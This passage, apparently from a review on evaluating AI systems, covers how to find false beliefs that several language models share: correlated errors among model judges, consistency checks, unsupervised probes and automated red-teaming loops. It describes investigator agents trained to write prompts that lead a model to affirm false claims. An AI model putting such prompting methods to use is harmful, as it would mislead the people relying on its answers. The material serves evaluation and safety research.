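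In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote.

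Manrique and colleagues describe these errors as shared misconceptions, which may be true of most of them. But each of the five questions that all 15 models missed had a feature that could explain the failure without a misconception. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none", which models tended to avoid. Another asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. A sixth question, which 14 models missed, included the option "thirty percent (10%)". When every model misses a question, the question is worth checking, but the models do not necessarily hold a false belief.

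Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlations do to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. For n judges it is

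n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With a correlation of 0.391, adding more judges of this kind could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

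Kohli tried weighting the judges' votes by accuracy and, separately, estimating each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. The section on experts covers peer prediction, which uses more information than a vote because it also asks respondents to guess how others will answer.

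The study is limited evidence about false beliefs for two reasons. Where all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, which looks more like a shared reading of the label than a mistake about the world. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But that estimate counts annotators as wrong only when they disagree with the majority, so a misconception that most of them share counts as the right answer.

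Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probes' mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it did not fall. This is probably because the companies train on much the same text.

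In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models from four companies 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, which Fukui attributes to the text the models all learned from. However, 75 of the 172 were about whether a script was "used for religion". Almost any script has been used to write a prayer at some point, so many of these could be disagreements about definitions. The other 97 are more likely to be shared errors.

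### The shared-error floor

Most questions have more than one possible wrong answer, so the models on a panel can all be wrong and still disagree, which makes the failure visible. If they all give the same wrong answer, the failure is hidden. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calls the rate of hidden failures the shared-error floor, because no check based on agreement can reduce it.

Liu calculates the floor from four quantities: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their mistakes, and the probability s that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the floor is

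sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

The terms in brackets multiply to the probability that all M models are wrong. They are derived by assuming that questions vary in difficulty, and vary more when ρ is higher. The factor sᴹ is the probability that the models all give the same answer when they are all wrong. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so s is 1. In that case, for two equally accurate models, the expression reduces to the formula for false agreement.

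If four models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.16% of questions. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, all four will be wrong on 7%. With that correlation, they will give the same wrong answer on 2.9% of questions if s is 0.8, and on 0.4% if s is 0.5.

Liu measured the floor on seven benchmarks with a panel of four models from different companies.

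| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | All four gave the same "wrong" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Competition mathematics | 60 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 1,319 | 1.4% |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 198 | 3.0% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 674 | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 1,000 | 14.3% |

Liu's summary that the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science is too simple, because OlympiadBench has a higher rate than GPQA. MMLU-Pro's high rate is more likely to come from attractive wrong options or errors in the answer key than from its ten-option format, which Liu says forces wrong answers to coincide. If four wrong models chose at random among the nine wrong options, they would all agree only about once in 729 cases.

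Liu's formula predicted the measured rates to within about one percentage point on average. However, it can't find shared errors without an answer key, because measuring a, ρ and s requires knowing the right answers to a few hundred questions. If the key is wrong in the same way as the models, all of these estimates will look better than they should.

### Six science questions that every model got "wrong"

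The GPQA rate of 3.0% comes from six questions, and Liu went through all of them.

| Question | What the models answered | What the key has | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity during a titration | pH 4.26, then 8.52 | 4.26; 8.52 | Grader error |
| Physics question with several correct statements | "1, 2, and 4" | "1, 2, 4" | Grader error |
| Enthalpy of formation | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g | Same quantity in another unit |
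| Absorption line from a distant source | An answer based on the hydrogen line | Cold atomic interstellar medium | Unclear |
| Product of a fluorination reaction | Right compound, without its spatial arrangement | Compound with its spatial arrangement | Shared omission |
| Revolutions of a particle in a synchrocyclotron | 2500 | 3536 | Probably a shared mistake |

Liu sets aside the two grader errors and counts the other four as real, which gives a lower bound of about 2%. A stricter count would be lower, because Liu says the two enthalpy figures are the same quantity. The models' answer was therefore not false, although they may have ignored a request for a particular unit.

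The models also had good reason to link the absorption line to hydrogen. Cold atomic hydrogen absorbs radiation at an energy of about 5.9 microelectronvolts, and at the stated distance the expansion of the universe would reduce that to about 3.9, the value in the question. If the models made a mistake, it was in a later step that Liu does not describe.

The best candidate is the question about the synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. All four models counted the revolutions the same way and got a result that differs from the answer key by a factor of √2. This suggests a shared assumption about the voltage the particle experiences on each pass, since random slips would not give four identical answers. However, Liu took the key as correct and did not report an independent derivation. The answers to the fluorination question leave out a detail, which is different from showing a false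 belief.

The rest of the GPQA results may contain more grading problems. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions, which is surprisingly low for models of this generation.

### When agreement is good evidence

Liu's main argument is that agreement among models is a strong sign of correctness when their wrong answers tend to differ. On MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those, partly because they rarely made mistakes on that benchmark. The AIME results are stronger evidence, because the panel's most common answer was wrong on 30% of the 2024 problems and 57% of the 2025 ones, yet the four models never all gave the same wrong answer.

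Choosing an answer by agreement between different models also worked better than choosing one model's most common answer. Liu had a single model attempt each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 12 times. Its most common answer was right on 11 problems. Choosing the attempt that best matched other models' answers was right on 17, the most possible, because none of the 12 attempts was right on the other 13. Attempts by the same model tended to share mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 within one model and 0.47 between models from different companies.

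These results fit with Kohli's, even though Kohli's panel gained almost nothing from voting and its errors were slightly less correlated. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that reason badly in different ways will rarely give the same answer. Kohli's task had only two wrong labels, so wrong models often agreed even when they had nothing else in common. Evaluators can make agreement more informative by using free-response questions instead of multiple-choice ones.

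The panel of models gave a unanimous answer on 26 GPQA questions and matched the key on 20 of them. Counting the two grader errors as correct raises this to 22, or 85%. Unanimity is therefore still useful evidence, but an evaluator who accepted every unanimous answer would miss every error that all the models share, and those are the errors that matter here.

### Consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers can all be true together, without needing an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops the idea for models whose individual answers people cannot verify. Each check uses a rule that if questions are related in a certain way, their true answers must also be related in a certain way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50%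 chance of getting through the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check cannot show which.

Fluri and colleagues applied such rules in three areas.

- **Chess.** Rotating a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any person, gave evaluations that differed by more than 0.25 (on a scale from −1 to 1) on 0.6% of 200,000 such positions.
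- **Forecasting.** The record time for a 100-metre race can only fall. GPT-4 made forecasts for successive years in which sporting records got worse.
- **Law.** Adding a crime to a defendant's record should not improve the chance of bail, but with GPT-3.5 it sometimes did.

When Fluri and colleagues made the chess program stronger by letting it search eight times as many positions, its failures fell only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

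Evaluators can run the same checks on their own answer key. A reader could have found the contradiction in the option "thirty percent (10%)" without knowing any Colombian law.

Gorbett and colleagues extended consistency checks from one model to two to measure shared errors. They paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true. For example, one pair consists of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims has accepted a false one. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a guaranteed minimum for how often the two models agree on a false claim.

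Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim. The real rate of false agreement is 10%, but the check proves only that it is at least 6%. On the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. The models' answers alone don't distinguish a flip from a correct judgement, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on those 4 pairs would make both models correct without changing their answers.

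In the experiments, contradictions accounted for 71–98% of the false agreement between models' stated answers. Much of this came from a tendency to answer yes to everything, and when Gorbett and colleagues corrected for it, the share fell to 30–78%, depending on the dataset. A model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently will make almost no contradictions, so the guaranteed minimum approaches zero no matter how many errors it shares with another model. Better models may therefore do better on this test without having fewer false beliefs.

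Better consistency checks cannot remove this limit, because a set of answers passes every such check if the answers could all be true together, even if some are false. A model trained on the medicine of 1975 could accept that stress and acid cause most ulcers and that reducing acid treats the cause, while rejecting that bacteria cause most ulcers and that antibiotics would help. These answers are consistent because they would all be correct if the doctors of 1975 had been right.

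Checks can detect such a belief only when it conflicts with something else the model accepts. If the 1975 model also accepted a report that patients recovered permanently after a course of antibiotics, comparing the two claims would expose a conflict. Checks are therefore most likely to find a shared error when they compare a theory with observations. Fewer of these conflicts remain as a field adjusts more of its other beliefs to fit the mistake.

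### Reading a model's knowledge without labels

Unsupervised elicitation tries to extract knowledge from a model without human labels. It is attractive for finding shared errors because a probe trained on human labels also learns the evaluators' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues proposed the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It gives a model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the internal activity each time. It then trains a probe that turns the activity into a probability of truth, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". The training minimises

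(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Burns and colleagues found that the method could work well with little data, and suggested that truth may be a salient feature inside models and relatively easy to find.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this training target has no special connection to truth. A probe can score perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. If the probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, both terms are exactly zero. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

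In one experiment, the probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many had learned to detect the added word. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion of the review from Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. Even when the prompt described only Alice's general outlook and never gave her view of the item, almost half of the probes learned her implied opinion on the items her outlook affected.

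*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that does not use probes. It searches for a complete set of true-or-false labels that is coherent, meaning that the model can predict each label from all the others and the labels do not contradict one another. The search starts with a handful of random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that improves the set and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, so that it does not get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

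In one task, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one more likely to be by the man. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true labels, while five human annotators reached about 60%. Wen and colleagues were so suspicious of their early results that they copied the data into a file without labels and had a co-author repeat the work with separate code.

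This is good evidence that a model can know more than the people who would otherwise label its training data. It is weaker evidence that the method would uncover a shared error. The annotators were near chance because the task is hard, and there was no single wrong answer that they and the model had both learned. On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues' method also performed as well as training on the recorded answers, but someone has already debunked every misconception in that benchmark, so a method could recover the answer key either by finding the truth or by repeating what careful writers say.

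Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model does not rate poems higher for mentioning the sun. The method can find a concept only if that concept is already prominent in the model.

### When something else stands out more than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another concept stands out more. They used probes, prompting methods and combinations of the two. One prompting method produces labels about as accurate as those from Wen and colleagues' full search with less compute, but they did not run the search itself. The models were 2024 versions of Llama 3.1, so current models may behave differently.

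In one experiment by Canavan and colleagues, the methods had to tell a correct solution to an arithmetic problem from an incorrect one. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the two at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the character's agreement had the largest effect because it was the most salient of the three features to the model.

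Another experiment used statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning. The two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method still sorted the statements more by politics than by accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combine many probes, but these were unreliable on the other tests, so no method performed well on every test.

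In further tests, some probes did worse when every claim in their training data was correct. This matters for audits of answer keys, where most entries are correct. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic, so auditors can learn little from their confidence about whether a question has a factual answer.

Canavan and colleagues name "human beliefs" among the features that may stand out more than truth. They did not test this directly, but there are good reasons to expect it. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and a writer's beliefs often predict the next sentence better than the truth does. For example, a model continuing a medical article from 1975 does best if it predicts what doctors thought then.

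"What people would say" also passes the tests that unsupervised methods rely on. People who accept a claim usually reject its opposite, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Popular beliefs also predict one another. For example, someone who thinks that stress causes ulcers will probably recommend rest. Labels that record human opinion can therefore be as coherent as labels that record the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, because even a more sophisticated search may find a model's simulation of somebody else's knowledge.

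Ordinary validation would make the confusion worse. If all 60 wrong answers in the 1,000-item benchmark's key reflect what the evaluators believe, a probe that tracked the truth perfectly would score 94% against the key, while one that tracked the evaluators' beliefs would score 100%. Anyone comparing the two scores would choose the second probe.

Training a probe on easy questions does not solve this either. Canavan and colleagues tried it with comparisons between numbers, hoping that a probe trained on questions people can answer would also work on questions they cannot. But on easy questions, the true answer is also the one people would give, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns to detect.

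To separate the two, evaluators need claims that they once believed but have since found to be false. Archived versions of corrected answer keys could supply some of these. Evaluators also need a model trained before the corrections, because one trained afterwards may have learned the new consensus from its training data. If a probe classifies the claims as false in the older model, it would be worth trying on claims that nobody has disputed.

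Probes can help decide which agreed answers to check first. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models' probes had both accepted and ranked them from the least confident verdicts to the most. Of the top 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. The ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A false claim that both probes accept with high confidence would end up near the bottom, so evaluators who use the ranking should also check a random sample of the confident answers.

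## Searching for false beliefs with human adversaries and automated red teaming

Benchmarks, audits and consistency checks usually start from questions that someone chose before knowing where the model fails. In adversarial discovery, a person or a program earns a reward for finding questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly. The searcher can ask about anything, including obscure claims that no benchmark will cover. But someone still has to decide that an answer is wrong, and if that judge shares the model's mistake, the searcher gets no reward for finding it.

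### Paying people to beat a machine

An early error bounty came from online advertising. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) worked with a classifier that scored web pages for hate speech so that advertisers could avoid it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If such a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a person checking random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. Those 20,000 pages will also include about 1,000 harmless ones that it wrongly marked as hateful.

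The usual shortcut is to check the pages the classifier labels with the least confidence. This finds near misses but skips the pages the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence, which Attenberg and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

Their first design paid people one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Separate, trusted judges decided what the page really contained. Several things went wrong:

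- Players waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so they could not tell if they were playing well.
- They mostly brought harmless pages that the classifier had marked as hateful, because those were easy to find.
- Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about every one.

The redesigned game showed players the classifier's verdict immediately and split the two types of mistake into separate tasks. It also paid larger bonuses for mistakes the classifier made with more confidence, up to a maximum at 100%.

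For comparison, students checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. In the hate-speech test, 9% of the sample were errors, compared with 27% of the players' submissions. On a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The classifier had been fully confident in a quarter of the mistakes the players found. A new model could learn patterns in the players' finds, so they were not just isolated oddities. That model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on the sample did poorly on the players' finds, so the two methods were finding different kinds of errors.

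The comparison somewhat favors the game because players saw the verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, and their abandoned attempts were not counted. The results compare submissions with sampled pages and do not account for the hours of work each method required.

Attenberg and colleagues also assumed that "the truth would not be in dispute if known". This is reasonable for most hate speech, but not for a bounty on shared errors. Someone who reports that a textbook is wrong gets no bonus if the judges believe the textbook, and will soon learn to report only mistakes the judges already recognize. Such a bounty should pay for evidence the judges can check without relying on their existing beliefs, such as a calculation that fails or two good sources that conflict.

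*Dynabench* (2021) brought this kind of search to language models with an online platform where people write examples to fool a live model and other people verify that the model was wrong. The paper notes that models become harder to fool as they improve. In the later rounds of ANLI, an earlier dataset built in the same way, fewer than one attempt in ten produced a verified error. In a reading-comprehension project, each valid example took longer to write when the model was stronger.

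People also tend to reuse attacks that worked before. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that annotators may fixate on a few of a model's weaknesses, and that adding many adversarial examples to a dataset can overemphasize rare events. A failure rate from an adversarial search is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model errs in ordinary use. According to *Dynatask* (2022), some later projects on the platform tried to increase variety by adding prompts to the page where people write their examples.

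### The automated loop

Researchers automated part of the search before language models were good enough to write questions. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divided a classifier's inputs into groups and used bandit algorithms to find the groups with the most confident mistakes. These algorithms try several options and gradually put more effort into those that produce better results.

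In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for another. "Red teaming" is a term from military exercises and computer security for attacking one's own side to find its weaknesses. A classifier scored the target model's replies for faults such as offensive language. They then trained the question-writing model on those scores, with a penalty that kept its questions close to ordinary language. A classifier can detect offensive replies tolerably well, but a search for false beliefs requires scoring replies for falsehood, which is much harder.

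Adapted to factual errors, the loop runs as follows.

1. **Propose a topic.** A model picks a subject, or the program draws a passage from a large collection of text.
2. **Generate claims.** A model writes short statements or questions, each of which somebody could check separately.
3. **Measure confidence.** The target answers each one several times. The program keeps those it answers the same way nearly every time.
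4. **Vary the wording and context.** The program rephrases the question, reverses it and asks it in a fresh conversation. It drops answers that change.
5. **Search near past failures.** A scoring signal marks some of the remaining answers as probably wrong, and the next round draws on similar material.
6. **Pass the survivors to a check.** Each surviving claim becomes a flag and goes to adjudication with the evidence against it.

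The third step needs care because many systems search for uncertainty. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a question generator to map what a model can and cannot answer confidently and accurately. This helps show where a model needs help, but a misconception is unlikely to lie near the boundary, because the model will probably answer a question about it as readily as one about a familiar fact.

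### What two recent searches cost and found

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loop of this kind called stochastic error ascent. It starts with 40 paragraphs from across Wikipedia. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, some of them rephrasings of others, and the target model answers them. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the program retrieves paragraphs with similar content and draws the next 40 from those. The program also stops using a paragraph as a starting point if the target does well on the paragraphs it led to.

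Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions. With GPT-4o as the target, writing the questions cost about $33 and answering them about $8. The answers from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length first, cost $48. In a shorter comparison on 2,000 questions, the tested models got 38% wrong on average, compared with 30% of the questions from an earlier method, AutoBencher. If that rate held over the longer run, finding each wrong answer from GPT-4o would cost about half a cent. Current models know more than those of 2024 and early 2025, so finding each error would cost more now.

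The guided search mattered, because when Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead, the error rate barely rose from round to round. This suggests that a model's failures cluster by subject. Their other headline result, finding some 40 times as many errors as a method called Automated Capability Discovery, is much less informative because they counted failed paragraphs for their own method and failed tasks for the other.

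Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained an "investigator" model to take a false answer and write a prompt that would lead the target model to support it. The investigator first drafts a reply that would support the falsehood, then writes a prompt that might produce that reply. Later rounds of training penalize strategies that earlier rounds relied on, so the prompts become more varied.

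The false answers came from TruthfulQA, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Given 25 attempts per falsehood, the investigator succeeded on 85% of them, and on 93% with attempts pooled across three rounds. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because if attempts were independent, prompts that worked 7% of the time would succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 84% of the time. An investigator that had only learned to guess prompts from replies, with no reward for success, reached 82%. The experiment also could not have found a new misconception, because every falsehood it used came from an existing list.

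### Scoring without a list of believed answers

Song and colleagues' search treats Wikipedia as its answer key, so, like an audit of disagreements, it can find only answers that differ from the key. If a Wikipedia paragraph is false and the model answers correctly, the program records a failure and looks for more like it.

The researchers' quality check could not expose Wikipedia's mistakes either. Five students compared 1,000 generated answers with the paragraphs they came from and passed all 1,000. This is good evidence that GPT-4o copied faithfully, but not that the paragraphs were true. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something else in Wikipedia. If the 1,000 answers were typical, about 33 of them were contradicted elsewhere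 in the encyclopedia.

Tests of faithfulness also miss errors in the source text. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) automates attacks on question answering in English and Arabic and looks for answers that depart from a supplied passage, so it would not flag an answer that repeats a mistake in the passage.

A search for false claims about software can run the code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that calls a compression tool that does not exist. A test on the real system catches this immediately, even if the programmer and the agent both believe the tool exists. But a test can miss requirements that nobody specified. In another of the paper's examples, a program that was supposed to store values kept only the random seed that had generated them and recreated the values on request. It passed because nobody had specified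 that it must store the values. A computer can also search for counterexamples to some mathematical claims, but most claims about history or law cannot be checked by running a program.

For those, evaluators could hold back primary data, such as original measurements or a parish register, that neither the writers of the answer key nor the model's training text drew on. If the data contradict an answer that the key and the model agree on, that is strong evidence that both are wrong. This method takes a lot of work, because someone has to find suitable records for each subject and keep them off the internet.

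*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) describes a related method that takes less effort, for systems meant to answer from a fixed set of documents. Its "canary" questions have answers that are verifiably absent from the documents, so a system that answers one must be drawing on its training. Such answers are often true when the question is about well-known facts, so accuracy scores do not reveal that the system went outside the documents. Canaries therefore show where a system would repeat a false belief if it had learned one, but they cannot identify the false belief itself.

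### Contradictions within Wikipedia

A consistency check between sources is the easiest of these signals to collect at scale. Semnani and colleagues' system, CLAIRE, takes one fact from a Wikipedia article and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that conflicts with it. It can also look up people with similar names and explain unfamiliar terms. It then scores the fact between 0 and 1 and shows a person the conflicting passages.

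Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those as real inconsistencies, a precision of 52%. Those 23 are 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%, which corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million facts across English Wikipedia. The true number is probably higher, because nobody searched by hand for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed.

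CLAIRE's recall is harder to estimate because Semnani and colleagues built the test set with CLAIRE's help, so it has too few of the contradictions that CLAIRE is bad at finding. On that set of 478 facts, CLAIRE's published accuracy and F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) imply that it caught about 86% of the inconsistent facts, with a precision of about 58%.

These contradictions also affect answer keys. FEVEROUS is a fact-checking dataset that labels claims according to whether Wikipedia supports them, and 7.3% of its "supported" claims conflict with another Wikipedia article. An annotator who had opened the other article could have given the opposite label. In one case, an article dates a French nobleman's title to 1515, while a table elsewhere gives 1492, the year of his birth, so somebody probably copied the wrong number. The table was still wrong when Bayer (2025)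 reported on the study in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*.

Most of the inconsistencies look like slips of this sort rather than misconceptions. Of all the examples collected, 55% concerned numbers, and in two fifths of those the numbers differed by only one unit. Semnani and colleagues call history the least reliable subject, at 17.7%, and mathematics one of the better ones, at 5.6%. These figures may be each subject's share of the total, which would partly reflect how much Wikipedia has on it. They cannot be rates of confirmed inconsistency, because even the figure for mathematics is well above the overall rate of 3.3%.

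The false flags mostly came from missing context. CLAIRE confused people with the same name, compared figures from different years and treated acceptable rounding as a conflict. In a trial on articles chosen because they contained several inconsistencies, eight experienced editors found 65% more per hour with the tool than with search engines and chatbots. One editor was still "very annoyed every time it was wrong". The computing for the whole project cost less than $4,000.

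*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) describes a much simpler search. Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, gave GPT-5 one featured article a day for 31 days and asked it to find at least one error in each. Featured articles have passed Wikipedia's strictest review, yet Bayer accepted at least one reported error in 28 of the 31. The instruction presupposes that an error exists, which invites false flags. For the fifteen articles from 6 to 20 October, GPT-5 raised 28 points. Bayer accepted 18, rejected 6, and left the other 4 undecided or ruled them beside the point, so precision was about 64% by his own judgement.

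Some of these errors had been visible to readers for years. One article listed a New York tower as having 67 stories in its opening and 70 in its summary box, apparently because of vandalism in 2020. Another equated 5 miles with 10 kilometers.

In another case, contradiction search could not settle whether a claim was false. The encyclopedia's article on the actor Chris Pratt stated that *People* magazine had ranked him second among the sexiest men of 2014. GPT-5 objected that the magazine names one winner and does not rank the rest. Bayer thought this was probably right, but he left the matter open because the news story cited in the article clearly supported the ranking. Since the article and its source agreed, only a third source, the magazine itself, could cast doubt on the claim.

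### One claim from proposal to flag

An example from Semnani and colleagues shows why the scoring signal matters. In 2024, the Wikipedia article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer stated that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, when Costa received the commission for a new ministry building in Rio de Janeiro.

Suppose a search on the topic of Brazilian architecture generates the false claim that Costa was 29 in 1936. A model that learned from the Niemeyer article might accept the claim in nine attempts out of ten. It might also answer 29 when asked how old Costa was when he got the commission. The claim would then have passed the tests of confidence and wording, and a search scored against the same article would record the answer as correct.

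Changing the context helps more, because in a fresh conversation the same model may well give Costa's year of birth as 1902, the year in his own article. A contradiction search finds that article, calculates that he turned 34 in 1936, and checks that both articles describe the same man by matching the ministry building they mention. It then flags the contradiction and attaches the two passages.

The next round would cover other ages and dates in the Niemeyer article. Niemeyer, born in December 1907, turned 29 at the end of 1936, so an editor may have given his age as Costa's. If so, other sentences from the same edit are worth checking.

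The two articles cannot both be right, but the birth date may be the mistake. To find out which is wrong, an adjudicator would need a source from outside Wikipedia, such as a birth record.

### How the search goes wrong

A program rewarded for getting wrong answers from a model will find trick questions. In one case, Li and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make a model affirm that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The successful prompt was a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story, inventing an enzyme called the "vampire's kiss". This counted as a hallucination, although the model was only writing fiction. The easiest remedy is to ask the model directly whether the claim is true in a new conversation, and to discard the finding if the model rejects the claim.

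Ambiguous claims can survive that test. Two Wikipedia articles give the formula of the mineral chrysoberyl as Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄, which list the same atoms in a different order. In Bayer's experiment, GPT-5 disputed a featured article's claim that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946, pointing to a road that the French had begun there in the early 1800s. According to the book that the article cited, the peninsula had no roads for vehicles until 1946 but did have primitive ones for pack animals. The claim was false as written, and Bayer corrected it, but someone who took "roads" to mean roads for vehicles would have seen no error. A search should store such qualifiers with the claim so that adjudicators don't have to argue about wording.

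Near-duplicate questions inflate the count of false beliefs found. Song and colleagues' 20,000 questions came from only 800 of the 28.8 million paragraphs in their collection. Twenty-five questions about one paragraph can repeatedly expose the same gap in a model's knowledge, so finding a false belief can cost more than the half a cent spent per wrong answer. Bounties have the same problem, because a hunter who finds one profitable mistake can keep rephrasing it. Evaluators can group the flags by the belief behind them and pay once for each group.

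A judge does the most damage when it shares the target's false beliefs. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the judge and the target were the same model. This mattered less than it might have, because the judge only had to decide whether a reply supported a statement already listed as false. In an open search, the judge has to decide what is false. If it shares the target's misconception, the false claim scores zero. Subjects where the two make the same mistakes therefore appear free of errors, and the search will steer away from them because it looks near past failures.

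A stronger judge helps only partly. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models as hallucination detectors and found large gaps between them. The models had more trouble locating and correcting errors than noticing them. The paper also notes that models can use knowledge from their training to spot factual errors, but this doesn't help when the judge shares the error, because its own knowledge is then wrong.

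Giving the judge a search engine may not solve the problem either. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether AI search agents find answers online or guess from memory and then search for confirmation. One of its tests removes the documents that support the answer and measures whether searching still helps. Evaluators could adapt this test to their judge by removing the passage its verdict should depend on. If the judge returns the same verdict with the same confidence, it probably relied on memory, and its approval is weak evidence that a claim is true.

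## Searching published theorems and findings for mistakes

Published papers are the closest thing to a record of what experts in a field believe, but specialists often know of mistakes that nobody has corrected in print. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that in mathematics such corrections exist "in the folklore of the community". Evaluators and models rely mostly on the published papers, so they can share a mistake that a few specialists know about.

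Mistakes in papers can also spread into professional practice. Jané and Mvududu (2026), in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, describe their project to audit published trials. By the project's count, its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles had cited the flawed trials.

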